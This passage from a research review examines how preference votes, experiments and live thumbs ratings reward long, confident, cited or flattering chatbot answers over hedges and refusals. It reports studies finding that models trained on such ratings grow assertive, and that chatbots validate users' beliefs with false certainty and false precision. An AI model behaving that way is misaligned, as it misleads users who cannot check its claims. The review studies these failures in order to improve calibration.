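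| One standard deviation more of ... | Change in rating (points) |
|---|---|
| length | +5.56 |
| similarity in meaning to the prompt | +3.69 |
| lists and headings | +1.93 |
| caution phrases | +0.05 |
| refusal or AI-disclaimer phrases | −2.14 |

These effects are modest compared with the 52-point gap between the best and worst answers in a typical conversation. Adding all twelve features raised the share of variation the regression explained from 19.5% to 25.6%. The effects were weaker but still present in later turns, where participants compared two answers from the same model. Length added 1.84 points there and refusal phrases subtracted 0.81, so the pattern doesn't come only from better models writing longer answers and refusing less.

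The standard error for caution phrases is 0.16, so an effect of even half a point is unlikely. But the list is mostly safety wording, such as "consult a", "seek professional help", "risk" and "harmful", and doesn't include "I think" or "probably". The result therefore shows that people didn't mind warnings, but not whether they minded hedges about facts. The list of refusal phrases is also broad, since it includes both "I cannot provide" and "as an AI", which can introduce a full answer. The 2.14-point drop is for a one-standard-deviation increase in such wording, not for a single refusal.

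Length matters for calibration because people may take it as a sign of accuracy. After each conversation, participants rated their favorite opening answer on several qualities, and they rated it as more "factual and informative" when it was longer than its rivals. The density of numbers and names, which Chen and colleagues used to measure factual content, made almost no difference. Before the conversations, the same people had rated the importance of factuality at 89 out of 100, close behind helpfulness. The longer answers may have been more accurate, since the study did not measure accuracy. But if length also makes wrong answers look right, users notice a smaller share of errors, which favors guessing according to the theory.

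The data are also three years old. The median answer was 57 words long, and a length limit cut off 13% of answers mid-sentence. Extra length may matter less to people who compare the much longer answers of current chatbots.

### Words of doubt in early training data

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined four sets of paired texts used to train an open-source reward model from the OpenAssistant project. Two sets came from OpenAI (one of answers written with the help of web searches, one of summaries), one came from Anthropic, and one was synthetic. The team counted how many of the chosen and rejected texts contained words of certainty, such as "I'm certain", or words of doubt, such as "I'm not sure" or "maybe".

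| | Chosen texts | Rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| Words of certainty | 2.72% | 2.95% |
| Words of doubt | 4.47% | 5.02% |

About 47% of texts with words of doubt were chosen, and 48% of texts with words of certainty, so both kinds of wording were slightly more common in rejected texts. The difference between them was clearer in direct comparisons, where annotators preferred texts with words of doubt 8% less often than texts with words of certainty and 9% less often than plain texts with neither. They also preferred plain texts to those with words of certainty. Zhou and colleagues concluded that annotators are biased against doubt rather than in favor of certainty.

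A preference for plain statements can still reward overconfidence, because readers take them as confident. In a separate test, the team showed 25 people the openings of answers to hard trivia questions. The participants were willing to rely on a plain "The answer is" nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on an opening with words of certainty.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a reward model picks up the preference. They gave the OpenAssistant model questions such as "What is the capital of X?", each followed by an opening such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, those expressing certainty 0.82, and those expressing doubt −1.86. If the scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, a plain opening would beat a doubtful one 99.7% of the time, a far stronger preference than the annotators' own.

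The reward model may have turned a slight tendency into a near-certain rule, in which case the later training step would damage calibration much more. But its scores on an unfinished sentence about an unnamed country may not carry over to real answers, because such models learn from full texts. It was also a single small model from the early years of chatbots.

The team also found that GPT-3 and Llama 2 used more words of doubt than of certainty before reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the reverse after it. The four datasets cannot fully explain this change. Training on them could lead a model to avoid words of doubt, but not to add words of certainty, which annotators slightly disliked.

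### Citations as a sign of certainty

A chatbot with web access can also appear sure of its claims by citing sources. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a separate tab on the Chatbot Arena site to collect 12,652 votes on 13 models with web search. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the votes and included standardized features of the answers to estimate how strongly each feature was associated with winning.

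Users favored answers with more citations. For about 800 conversations, the team then had a language model check whether each cited page supported the claim beside it. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, so an increase of one standard deviation in either would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

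This is some of the most direct evidence that voters miss errors they could have caught by clicking the link. It fits the theory's case of a low error-detection rate, in which voters approve answers because they look well supported. It doesn't show how voters react to stated confidence, because an answer with many citations can still hedge.

Answer length had a coefficient of 0.33 overall but 0.16 for simple factual questions. Longer answers therefore had less of an advantage on the questions for which calibration is easiest to define.

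Miroyan and colleagues also tested how reliable the votes were by having three expert annotators judge 100 of the pairs. Excluding ties, the experts agreed with the user 68% of the time. The researchers argue that some disagreement is natural because only the user knows what the question was meant to find out. This is a good defense of votes on recommendations or style but a weaker one for votes on facts, since a railway's opening date doesn't depend on why somebody asked.

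### Refusals lose more than hedges

The evidence that raters penalize refusals is stronger than the evidence that they penalize hedges. On Chatbot Arena, refusals won one in eight votes. In PRISM they won about a third, and in the regression, refusal wording lowered ratings even after adjusting for length. Answers that admitted uncertainty did much better, winning 41% of votes on Chatbot Arena, about half in the other two datasets, and 47% in the older training data if words of doubt count as admitting uncertainty.

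MultiPref is the exception, with refusals winning 59% of the votes. This is probably because it includes harmful requests, as some of its prompts come from an Anthropic dataset on harmlessness. When two answers differed in harmfulness, MultiPref's annotators chose the less harmful one about two-thirds of the time, while Chatbot Arena voters did so only about a third of the time. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), an audit of seven preference datasets, likewise found that Chatbot Arena users tend to vote against refusals, often in favor of toxic content.

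Other differences between the datasets may contribute. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found more invalid claims by users in Chatbot Arena than in Anthropic's data, and many more users who showed little openness. A correction or a careful hedge may do worse with such users.

The refusal figures are limited as evidence about calibration because some of the refusals involve harmful requests. Gemini's label and the PRISM word list can both cover refusals of a request ("I can't help you make that") and abstentions ("I don't know when the line opened"), and neither analysis reports the two separately. Users' anger at refused requests could therefore account for much of the penalty. More direct evidence comes from an experiment in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), where people were more satisfied with hallucinated answers than with refusals.

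### Why correlations can't settle the matter

Two answers to the same question can differ in correctness as well as wording. One model may hedge and get the answer wrong because it lacks the relevant knowledge, while another gives the correct answer plainly. In that case, raters are right to prefer the plain answer.

A short calculation shows how much this could explain. Suppose voters don't care about wording at all. When only one answer is right, they choose it with probability w, and otherwise they pick at random. If the plain answers are right more often than the hedged ones by a margin g, the hedged answers win this share of votes:

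0.5 − g × (w − 0.5)

On Chatbot Arena, answers that admitted more uncertainty won 41% of the time. Lower accuracy could produce that result even if voters didn't dislike hedging. If voters choose the more correct answer 90% of the time, the hedged answers would have to be 22.5 percentage points less accurate. Voters chose the answer that Gemini called more correct only 68% of the time, and at that rate the gap would have to be 50 points, which is hard to believe. But Gemini's correctness labels are unreliable, so the true rate could be a good deal higher, and accuracy could explain much or perhaps all of the penalty.

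Another possible explanation is that answers that admitted more uncertainty were usually shorter, and voters were reacting to their length. The less verbose answer won about 42% of Chatbot Arena votes, almost the same share as the answer that admitted more uncertainty. Findeis and colleagues scored each trait separately, so their results can't rule out this explanation. Length is a less convincing explanation for refusals, which lose by a much wider margin on Chatbot Arena. Chen and colleagues also still found a penalty for refusals in PRISM after adjusting for length.

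Only experiments that change an answer's wording but not its correctness or length can show whether people dislike hedging itself. A reward model, however, learns from preference data in which all three vary together. If people prefer hedged answers less often because those answers are more often wrong, a reward model that can't check facts may still learn to score hedging low, and training would then remove the hedge but leave the error.

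### Votes and thumbs

A preference between two answers doesn't determine how a user would rate either one alone. If both answers are poor, one still wins the vote, although both might have earned a thumbs-down. If a user finds both answers good but slightly prefers the plain one to the hedged one, the plain answer wins every time, although the user might give either a thumbs-up in an ordinary chat. Votes between answers can therefore make a small dislike of hedging look large.

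A side-by-side comparison also shows the voter when two answers disagree. Someone who sees "1871" in one answer and "1874" in the other knows that at least one is wrong and has a reason to check, while a chatbot user who sees only a confident "1871" gets no such warning. Confident errors may therefore do better in thumbs ratings than in votes, even if hedges do too.

PRISM's ratings are closer to thumbs ratings than votes are, because participants gave each answer its own score. But participants also saw the rival answers and had to rate all of them, while users of live products leave most answers unrated. Neither votes nor PRISM's ratings can show whether a user who gets a single hedged answer would press thumbs-up, press thumbs-down or move on without rating it.

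## How people rate hedged and confident answers in experiments

An experiment can show people the same answer with and without a hedge, so that differences in accuracy can't explain their reactions. Like the preference datasets, such experiments test only whether people favor confident answers. Some researchers asked people how likely an answer was to be right, others recorded whether people acted on it, and a few asked how good it was or whether people would use the chatbot again. Only the last two questions measure approval, which is what a thumbs-up expresses.

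### Belief that an answer is right

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States to estimate the chance that a chatbot's answers were right. Each person judged 40 answers to exam or trivia questions. They could read the model's explanation but not see its internal probability.

The first 122 participants read the models' usual explanations. For a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, they rated the right one as more likely to be correct only 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities ranked such pairs correctly 75% to 78% of the time. Participants who rated their own knowledge of a subject highly did no better than the others.

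The other 179 participants read explanations that said "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", at three different lengths. Each step toward certainty raised people's estimates, for every model. Longer explanations also raised them, without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. This supports the suspicion from the PRISM ratings that people take length as a sign of accuracy. One weakness is that the models wrote a new explanation for each level of confidence and sometimes added reasons for doubt. In the shortest versions, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]", only the hedge changed, and it still lowered people's estimates.

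Small differences in wording can have a large effect on whether people rely on an answer. In the trivia test by Zhou and colleagues, 4% of participants would rely on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% on "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% on "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% on "I am certain it's". Nearly 90% would rely on an answer with a plain opening, so even "pretty sure" made an answer much less convincing. The test was small, so these percentages are rough.

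### Errors behind a confident tone

People checking answers for errors can also miss them when the tone is confident. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had five models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They used a hidden instruction to ask the models to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in the answers, another rated overall quality from 1 to 5, and a third rated how assertive the answers were. The researchers also checked 300 answers themselves to estimate the real error rates. The table leaves out answers in which the model refused the task.

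| Tone | Crowdworkers marked a factual error | Researchers found a factual error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 0.57 |
| normal | 4.3% | 20.3% | 0.21 |
| assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 0.09 |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. This suggests that many crowdworkers didn't follow the instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google.

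The ratio is a rough estimate of d, the share of errors that raters notice. In the main example from the theory, abstaining could be the better choice only if users noticed more than 40% of errors. The crowdworkers fell well short of that for normal and assertive answers. The estimate has three weaknesses: the researchers' figures rest on about 60 answers or fewer for each tone, the researchers knew what they were testing, and some of the crowdworkers' marks may have been false alarms.

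The quality scores are closer to a thumbs rating, because raters scored how happy they would be with each answer as a user. Cautious answers scored lowest, and assertive ones scored slightly higher than normal ones. Across all answers, quality and assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68. This is weaker evidence about tone than the error counts, because the cautious instruction also raised refusals from 3.5% to 24% and made answers shorter. Hosking and colleagues also point out that raters may see a good answer as assertive because it is good. In a separate analysis of ordinary answers, refusals lowered the quality score most, and factual errors had a much smaller effect.

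Hosking and colleagues also found preliminary evidence that reinforcement learning on human preferences makes models more assertive. At the same quality score, raters found Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained this way, more assertive than Command 52B, which Cohere fine-tuned on preference scores without reinforcement learning. The two models differ in many other ways, which could also explain the result.

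### Better decisions and lower approval

Hedged answers can improve people's decisions while making them like the chatbot less. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) measured both effects in one experiment with 404 US crowdworkers. Participants each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could consult any source. 290 of them also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on the other four. For one group, half of the answers opened with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like", and for another, half opened with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The answers were otherwise identical across groups.

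| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the system | 80.9% | 74.8%* | 77.6% |
| Gave the right final answer | 63.9% | 72.8%* | 67.9% |
| Confidence in the system's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66* | 3.80 |
| Belief that the system is trustworthy (1–5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 |
| Desire to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91* | 3.36 |

People who saw first-person hedges were nearly nine percentage points more accurate than the group without hedges, but their desire to use the system was 0.34 points lower, about a third of a standard deviation. The hedges did not lower people's general belief that the system was capable and honest. One participant said the system was "very non-committal in its answers so I didn't feel I could ...".

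Part of the benefit came from extra checking. In the first-person group, people ran their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. This fits the case in the theory where a hedge makes people notice more errors and so approve of the answer less. People without access to the system got 74.2% right, more than any other group, because the system's wrong answers misled many of those who saw them.

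Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones. The hedges still helped because they made people warier of a system that was wrong half the time. In the first-person group, a hedge lowered people's accuracy by 3.0 points when the system was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the system was wrong. At those rates, random hedges would help only if the system was wrong on more than about a quarter of questions. For hedges to help with a more accurate chatbot, it would need to hedge more often on answers that were likely to be wrong. This threshold is very rough because both estimates come from an exploratory analysis.

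When a hedge makes people doubt the model, they also need a way to find a better answer. Steyvers and colleagues simulated well-placed hedges by keeping only the responses in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. People's estimates then tracked the model's real accuracy much better, but their own answers to the exam questions did not improve. When participants overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

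### Where the hedges fall

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) compared perfectly placed hedges with those a model could place itself. In the experiment, 210 people in the United Kingdom saw recorded conversations from a puzzle game. A human player described a piece, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose one from a set that the player couldn't see. Participants took the player's position and said whether they would accept the move, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction.

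Each participant saw one version of the messages, with 41 to 43 people per version. The model had picked the right piece in only about 36% of the moves. The last column is the average of the two acceptance rates, weighted by that proportion.

| Version | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Accepted overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| original message | 79% | 78% | 79% |
| plus a description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% | 65% |
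| plus a description, and hedges on wrong moves only | 74% | 36% | 50% |
| plus a description, and hedges based on the model's uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 54% |
| original message, with the board visible | 65% | 30% | 43% |

With the original messages, people accepted right and wrong moves about equally often, so acceptance did not indicate accuracy (f ≈ d in the approval model). People accepted moves much less often overall with the most useful messages. A reward model trained on these responses would score the vague original messages highest, even though people who saw them could not spot a mistake.

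To place hedges perfectly, the researchers used the correct answers to add a hedge to 36 wrong moves, about half of the total. Acceptance of those moves fell from 59% with the description alone to 34% with the hedge added (p = 0.014). Acceptance of right moves, none of which had a hedge, fell from 79% to 74%, a difference that was not significant.

A working chatbot does not have the correct answers to guide its hedging. The other hedged version instead added a hedge whenever the model's own stated beliefs were spread widely over different pieces. This put hedges on 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones. Hedged moves were wrong 69% of the time, compared with 64% for all moves, so the hedges were little better than random. On the 13 hedged right moves, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%, but this drop rests on very few moves, and Poelitz and colleagues did not test it for significance. Acceptance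 fell by 18 points across all right moves (p = 0.09) and from 57% to 41% on the 29 hedged wrong moves (p = 0.22). With about 42 people in each group, the experiment could easily miss real effects of this size.

A firmer result is that the gap between acceptance of right and wrong moves was significantly smaller with the model's own hedges (10 points) than with perfect hedges (37 points). Badly placed hedges may also make answers without hedges look safer. Acceptance of unhedged wrong moves rose from 56% to 62%, though this could be chance.

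The experiment measured what people said they would do, not whether they liked the messages. Someone may be grateful for a warning and reject the move because of it. The acceptance rates therefore show how a hedge changes decisions, but they would predict thumbs ratings only if people rate answers by whether they act on them.

### Uncertainty or bad hedging?

A defender of ratings could reply that people dislike badly placed or formulaic hedges, not uncertainty itself. If so, hedging well would not lower a chatbot's ratings, and training on ratings would improve its hedging rather than reduce it.

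The experiments partly support this reply. The hedges that made people want to use Kim's system less came from a few fixed phrases, and half of them were attached to correct answers. Impersonal hedges had the same faults but did not reduce the desire to use the system, so wording matters. The impersonal hedges also had smaller effects on agreement and accuracy, neither significant, so they may have reduced approval less partly because people took less notice of them.

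The wording of a hedge also matters to annotators. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) compared hedges that a model had adapted to the context with the repetitive hedges from an earlier training method. Annotators preferred the adapted hedges 98% of the time for naturalness and 95% for helpfulness. Both sets of answers contained hedges, so the comparison doesn't show whether people like a well-written hedge as much as an answer without one.

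Where the hedges are placed is harder to defend as an explanation, because a user who can't tell right answers from wrong ones can't tell whether a particular hedge is justified, and so can't reward good placement in a single rating. In the puzzle experiment, people accepted 49% of the right moves that carried the model's own hedges and 41% of the wrong ones, so they discounted both. Someone who used a chatbot for months might learn that its hedges were reliable and come to value them, but all the participants here used the system in a single session, so they had little chance to learn this.

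A better test would give people who can't check the facts one answer each, either plain or with a natural-sounding hedge, and let them choose a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or no rating. None of these experiments did this. The reply is therefore plausible about how hedges are worded, but its point about where they are placed applies only to users who can check answers or who have learned to trust the hedges.

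### Agreement and approval

Experiments on sycophancy measure approval more directly, though they vary whether the chatbot supports the user rather than how confident it sounds. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two such experiments. In the first, 804 people read about a personal conflict in which an online community had judged the narrator in the wrong. They then saw an AI answer that either sided with the narrator or agreed with the community. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds.

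In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, a difference of 0.64 points on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and 0.46 in the second. They also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to return to it. After the live chats, people who had used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than people who had used the other one. These results are good evidence that people approve of answers that confirm their view, even when most outsiders would disagree, but only indirect evidence about calibration, because personal quarrels have no verifiable correct answer.

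Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, reached a different result with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, such as investing money, forecasting the stock market and sharing with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and then used a standard chatbot, a more sycophantic one or no chatbot. They rated the more sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable than the standard one (both p < 0.01). They were also less willing to use it again, though the evidence is weaker (p < 0.10).

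The two results are compatible because the studies compared different levels of sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot about as sycophantic as commercial ones with one that was not sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a typical chatbot with a more sycophantic version. The typical chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning, and the more sycophantic version was 59 points more likely. Approval may therefore rise with sycophancy up to roughly the level of current chatbots and then fall. The tasks may also matter, since people want useful facts for an investment and may want comfort after a quarrel.

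Ratings may similarly peak at a moderate level of confidence, because annotators in the older training data preferred plain statements to ones with added words of doubt or certainty.

### From experiments to one tap

The users most relevant to thumbs ratings are those who ask a factual question without knowing the answer and rate the reply without checking it. Steyvers' trivia participants were in much the same position, since they were told not to look anything up. For such users, a hedge should make an answer seem less likely to be right, and a long explanation should make it seem more likely. The effect on ratings depends on how much people base a thumbs-up on perceived accuracy.

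Chatbot users probably miss errors too, and may miss more than crowdworkers do. Crowdworkers missed most errors in answers with a normal tone even though they had clear instructions to check facts, and chatbot users have no such instructions.

If users notice 21% of errors, as the ratio for normal answers suggests, then under the earlier formula a hedge raises expected approval only when the answer has less than a 5% chance of being right. This result depends heavily on the earlier assumptions about how much approval a hedge loses (0.1) and saves (0.4), which none of the experiments measured.

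Kim's finding about approval is a better guide to the direction of the effect on chatbot ratings than to its size. Participants judged the whole system once, after eight questions, half of which it answered wrongly, while a chatbot user rates one answer at a time. But like most chatbot users, they didn't know how much the hedges had helped them when they gave their judgment. Someone who avoids a mistake because of a hedge may never find out, and so has no reason to rate the answer higher for it.

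The experiments also required every participant to respond. In a live product, users who search elsewhere because an answer is hedged, as in Kim's experiment, may never come back to rate it. Some reward models would count the missing rating against the hedged answer.

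## What thumbs ratings in live products respond to

Most users of live products ignore the rating buttons. Several teams have studied the ratings that users do leave, without training a model on them. They mainly tested whether users favor unwarranted confidence, which would be the first step toward a miscalibrated chatbot. One experiment also tested a reward model.

### Who rates and how often

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from 372 programmers who used Google's internal coding assistant. The programmers rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 exchanges. Users rate more often on some public sites. *Ai2 Scholar QA* (2025) reports 2,433 thumbs ratings on 30,200 questions to a tool that summarizes scientific literature. *Worth the Wait* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied compar:IA, a French government site where visitors compare answers from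 two anonymous models and can give each answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The largest collection is in *Who's in Charge* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed 563,612 rated interactions with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from October 2024 to November 2025.

| Product | Share rated | Positive share of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Google's coding assistant | 0.6% of exchanges | not reported |
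| BlenderBot 3 | less than 5% of messages | about half |
| Scholar QA | at most 8% of questions | 85% |
| compar:IA (first answers) | 8.8% of answers | 68% |
| Claude | not reported | 79.8% |

People say they rate more often than these logs suggest. In a survey of ChatGPT users for *Constraining Participation* (2024), about 29% of those who reported how often they pressed the thumbs buttons said they did so most times or every time they used the chatbot. Some may have misremembered, and someone who rated only one response in a long conversation could still count that as a time they pressed the buttons.

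The mix of ratings changes over time, even within one product. The share of Claude's ratings that were positive rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025. Over the same period, the share of rated conversations about software development fell, while the share about topics such as mental health and relationships grew. A company that trains on a year of ratings is therefore combining ratings from different groups of users, on different subjects and for different versions of the chatbot.

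### Conversations that may distort beliefs

Sharma's team, from Anthropic and two other institutions, studied whether chatbots weaken people's judgment. A small Claude model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded three kinds of risk in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also checked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message the chatbot had written. The team compared the share of positive ratings in each group with the 79.8% baseline.

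| What the chatbot may distort | Example | Ratings when the risk was moderate or severe | Ratings when harm seemed to have occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | it confirms a questionable belief | above baseline | above baseline |
| Value judgments | the user lets it decide what is right or wrong | above baseline | well below baseline |
| Actions | the user leaves major decisions to it | above baseline | well below baseline |

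This pattern fits the theory that approval depends on whether users notice errors. People who regretted a message to a former partner knew that something had gone wrong and gave low ratings, while people who had adopted a false belief mostly didn't know it was false and gave high ones.

However, the signs used to identify harm may account for part of this pattern. Typical signs of an adopted belief were remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", while signs of a distorted action included "I should have listened to my own intuition". The first is close to praise and the second to a complaint, so it is unsurprising that the first group gave more thumbs-up ratings. This objection applies less to the results for moderate or severe risk, because Claude Opus 4.5 could assign those grades without any such remark.

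Some of the conversations also involved overconfidence. In a separate sample of ordinary Claude conversations from December 2025, Claude most often distorted beliefs by validating what the user already thought, frequently with words such as "CONFIRMED" or "100% certain". The next most common distortion was false precision, meaning specific answers to questions nobody could answer precisely. Invented facts were rarer. Many of the claims were about what another person was thinking or feeling, which the user had little chance of checking.

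If the rated conversations were similar, users gave high ratings to many answers that were far more confident than the evidence allowed. Sharma and colleagues did not measure calibration or rate overconfidence separately from flattery, so flattery alone could explain the high ratings.

### Other explanations for the high ratings

The team treated each rating as a judgment of the whole conversation up to that point. A user who received nine useful answers and one false confirmation might press thumbs-up because of the nine. Users didn't rate alternative answers, such as a less certain reply to the same person, so the comparison is between different conversations and often different users. The team found similar patterns across all subjects, so it is unlikely that the patterns appear only because some topics get better ratings than others.

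Timing could explain a small part of the difference. Moderate and severe cases became more common after May 2025, when ratings overall were also more positive. If every such case had come from June to October 2025, when 82.9% of ratings were positive, timing alone would have put the group about three points above the overall baseline. Comparing ratings within each month would remove this effect.

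Differences in who rates could matter more. Suppose 70% of users are pleased with ordinary conversations, and the same share are pleased with conversations that confirm a questionable belief. In ordinary conversations, 1% of pleased users and 1% of displeased users leave a rating, so 70% of ratings are positive. If being told they were right makes pleased users more inclined to give thanks, and 2% of them rate while displeased users still rate at 1%, the positive share rises to 82% with no change in how many users are pleased. Anthropic notes that people are more likely to rate a conversation that was notably helpful or notably problematic.

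This kind of selection makes the ratings a poor measure of what users in general prefer, but it doesn't make them safer for training. A reward model learns from the users who rate answers. If users are unusually likely to press thumbs-up after the chatbot confirms their beliefs, the model can learn to give higher scores to answers that confirm users' beliefs, whatever the users who don't rate answers think.

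Claude's grading adds some uncertainty. Over 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's, but a one-level error can move a conversation from mild to moderate, and so into the group the team analyzed.

Sharma and colleagues also checked whether the risk in a subject rose in months when that subject made up more of the rated conversations. The correlation was 0.92 for mental health and −0.92 for software development. This is weak evidence of what users like, since any two trends that rise over the same 14 months will be correlated. A subject's share can also grow when users dislike a change in the chatbot, if they dislike it less in that subject than in others.

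### A standard reward model

The same team tested whether an Anthropic reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers also favored such answers. They wrote 360 artificial conversations, each ending with a request likely to draw one, such as a request to confirm the user's suspicion or make a decision for them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged which ones supported the distortion. The team then used the reward model for best-of-N sampling.

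Choosing the highest-scoring of N answers barely changed the share of distorting answers, even as N increased. The reward model did not show the strong preference for such answers that the thumbs ratings seemed to suggest, but it did not penalize them either.

In one example, an overwhelmed user with a work deadline asked the chatbot to decide what to do next. Both answers advised eating first, then returning to work. The reward model gave a score of 0.84 to the answer that gave firm orders. It gave −0.14 to the other, which added that the user knew the situation better and asked what sounded more doable. If these scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the firmer answer had a 73% chance of being preferred. The team picked this example to show that the model sometimes scores such answers higher, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

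The flat result may mean that training for honesty and harmlessness offsets what users reward in raw ratings. In that case, adding thumbs data to a full reward model would carry less risk than using the ratings alone. But the result could also come from a difference in test design, since best-of-N sampling compares answers to the same request, while the thumbs analysis compares conversations that differ in many ways. If the high ratings came from the kinds of people who seek validation, and not from the answers, even a reward model trained on thumbs might show no preference between answers to one request. Training and testing such a model would have shown which explanation is right, but the team did not do this.

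The judging model was also unreliable. It sometimes classified two answers differently for no apparent reason, or because one added a phrase such as "but you know best" to the same advice.

### The same words, rated differently

Ratings can change even when the answer does not. From March 2026, compar:IA stored some answers for reuse. When a visitor typed a question that the same model had recently answered, the site randomly chose between replaying a stored answer and requesting a fresh one, which appeared as the model wrote it. Replays were meant to appear gradually too, but a software fault usually made them appear almost at once. The median replay took 0.3 seconds to arrive in full, and the median fresh answer took 4.3 seconds.

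Chen and colleagues identified 11,699 answers that could have been either fresh or replayed. Because the choice was random, neither the visitors nor their questions differed systematically between the two groups. Replayed answers were only 1.3% longer than fresh ones from the same model to the same question.

When both answers on the screen were fresh, 5.6% received a thumbs-up and 1.5% a thumbs-down. When a replay appeared beside a fresh answer, the replay's thumbs-up rate was 3.0 percentage points lower and its thumbs-down rate 2.1 points higher. This was partly because the other answer was still appearing, which made the replay look worse. But even when both answers were replays, the thumbs-up rate was 1.4 points lower and the thumbs-down rate 0.9 points higher than when both were fresh. Replaying an answer made its ratings less favorable but made no significant difference to how many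 people rated it.

A second comparison was limited to texts that had appeared in both forms, so the wording was identical. The replayed versions again received fewer thumbs-up ratings (by 1.3 points) and more thumbs-down ratings (by 1.1 points). Visitors who voted between the two models could also attach labels to their choice. They were 7 points more likely to call the same text incorrect when it was a replay, and 23 points less likely to call it complete. Chen and colleagues caution that voters may use these labels to justify a choice, so the labels don't prove that people believed the answer was wrong.

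Most of the repeated questions were short, and ten of them accounted for 62% of the answers. People who visit a site to compare models may also rate differently from people who use a chatbot for work. The effect may therefore be larger or smaller in other products, but the experiment shows that a thumbs rating can depend on something other than the text.

Waiting times had a smaller effect. Among answers that appeared gradually, those that took twice as long as usual for their length had a thumbs-up rate about 0.2 points lower and a thumbs-down rate 0.2 points higher. Answers shown beside a slow one got more thumbs-up ratings, probably because visitors could read and rate them while they waited.

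These effects matter for training because a reward model's input usually includes the text of a response but not how it was delivered. If delivery is unrelated to wording, it only adds noise. But if a chatbot took longer over difficult questions and then hedged its answers, the reward model could learn to score hedged answers lower, partly because the wait annoyed users. The effect of waiting was small on compar:IA, so this bias would probably be minor.

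### Ratings and verified accuracy

The most useful study for calibration would have experts check thousands of rated answers and report how often users gave a thumbs-up to confident wrong answers and to hedged wrong ones. Even simple comparisons of thumbs ratings with verified correctness appear to be rare. The BlenderBot study by Xu and colleagues comes closest, but it did not check facts.

Other studies surveyed users' opinions or recorded what they did with the answers. *Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design* (2025) tested a system that comments on students' solutions to physics problems. Students rated the correctness of the comments at 4.3 on average in the 27 cases where the comments were right and 4.0 in the 9 cases where they were wrong, which was not a significant difference. Only two students mentioned errors when they wrote about the comments.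 With so few wrong cases, the study could have missed a moderate difference, but the students didn't catch most of the mistakes.

*Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses* (2024) separates real accuracy from perceived accuracy. The researchers planted errors in some answers and asked people how correct and how satisfying each answer was. Satisfaction correlated with perceived correctness (0.63), but the planted errors had no significant effect on people's ratings. Users therefore seem to care about accuracy, but those who can't detect errors reward answers that only appear accurate. In a second experiment, on questions with several viewpoints, people did notice biased or incomplete answers and were less satisfied with them.

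Trained professionals miss errors too. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes an assistant that advised clinicians in 16 Kenyan clinics in 2024. Physicians who reviewed 1,469 records found harmful recommendations in 115, and 67 of these recommendations reached the final documentation. If the clinicians removed every harmful recommendation they noticed, they noticed at most 42%. The study recorded the clinicians' actions rather than their ratings of the advice, and a busy clinician may leave a suggestion in a record without approving of it.

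According to the theory, ratings should track accuracy best in programming, where mistakes often show up quickly. The logs from Google's coding assistant can't be used to test this, because Nam and colleagues did not check whether the rated code worked. They warn that a developer may be satisfied with a plausible but subtly wrong answer.

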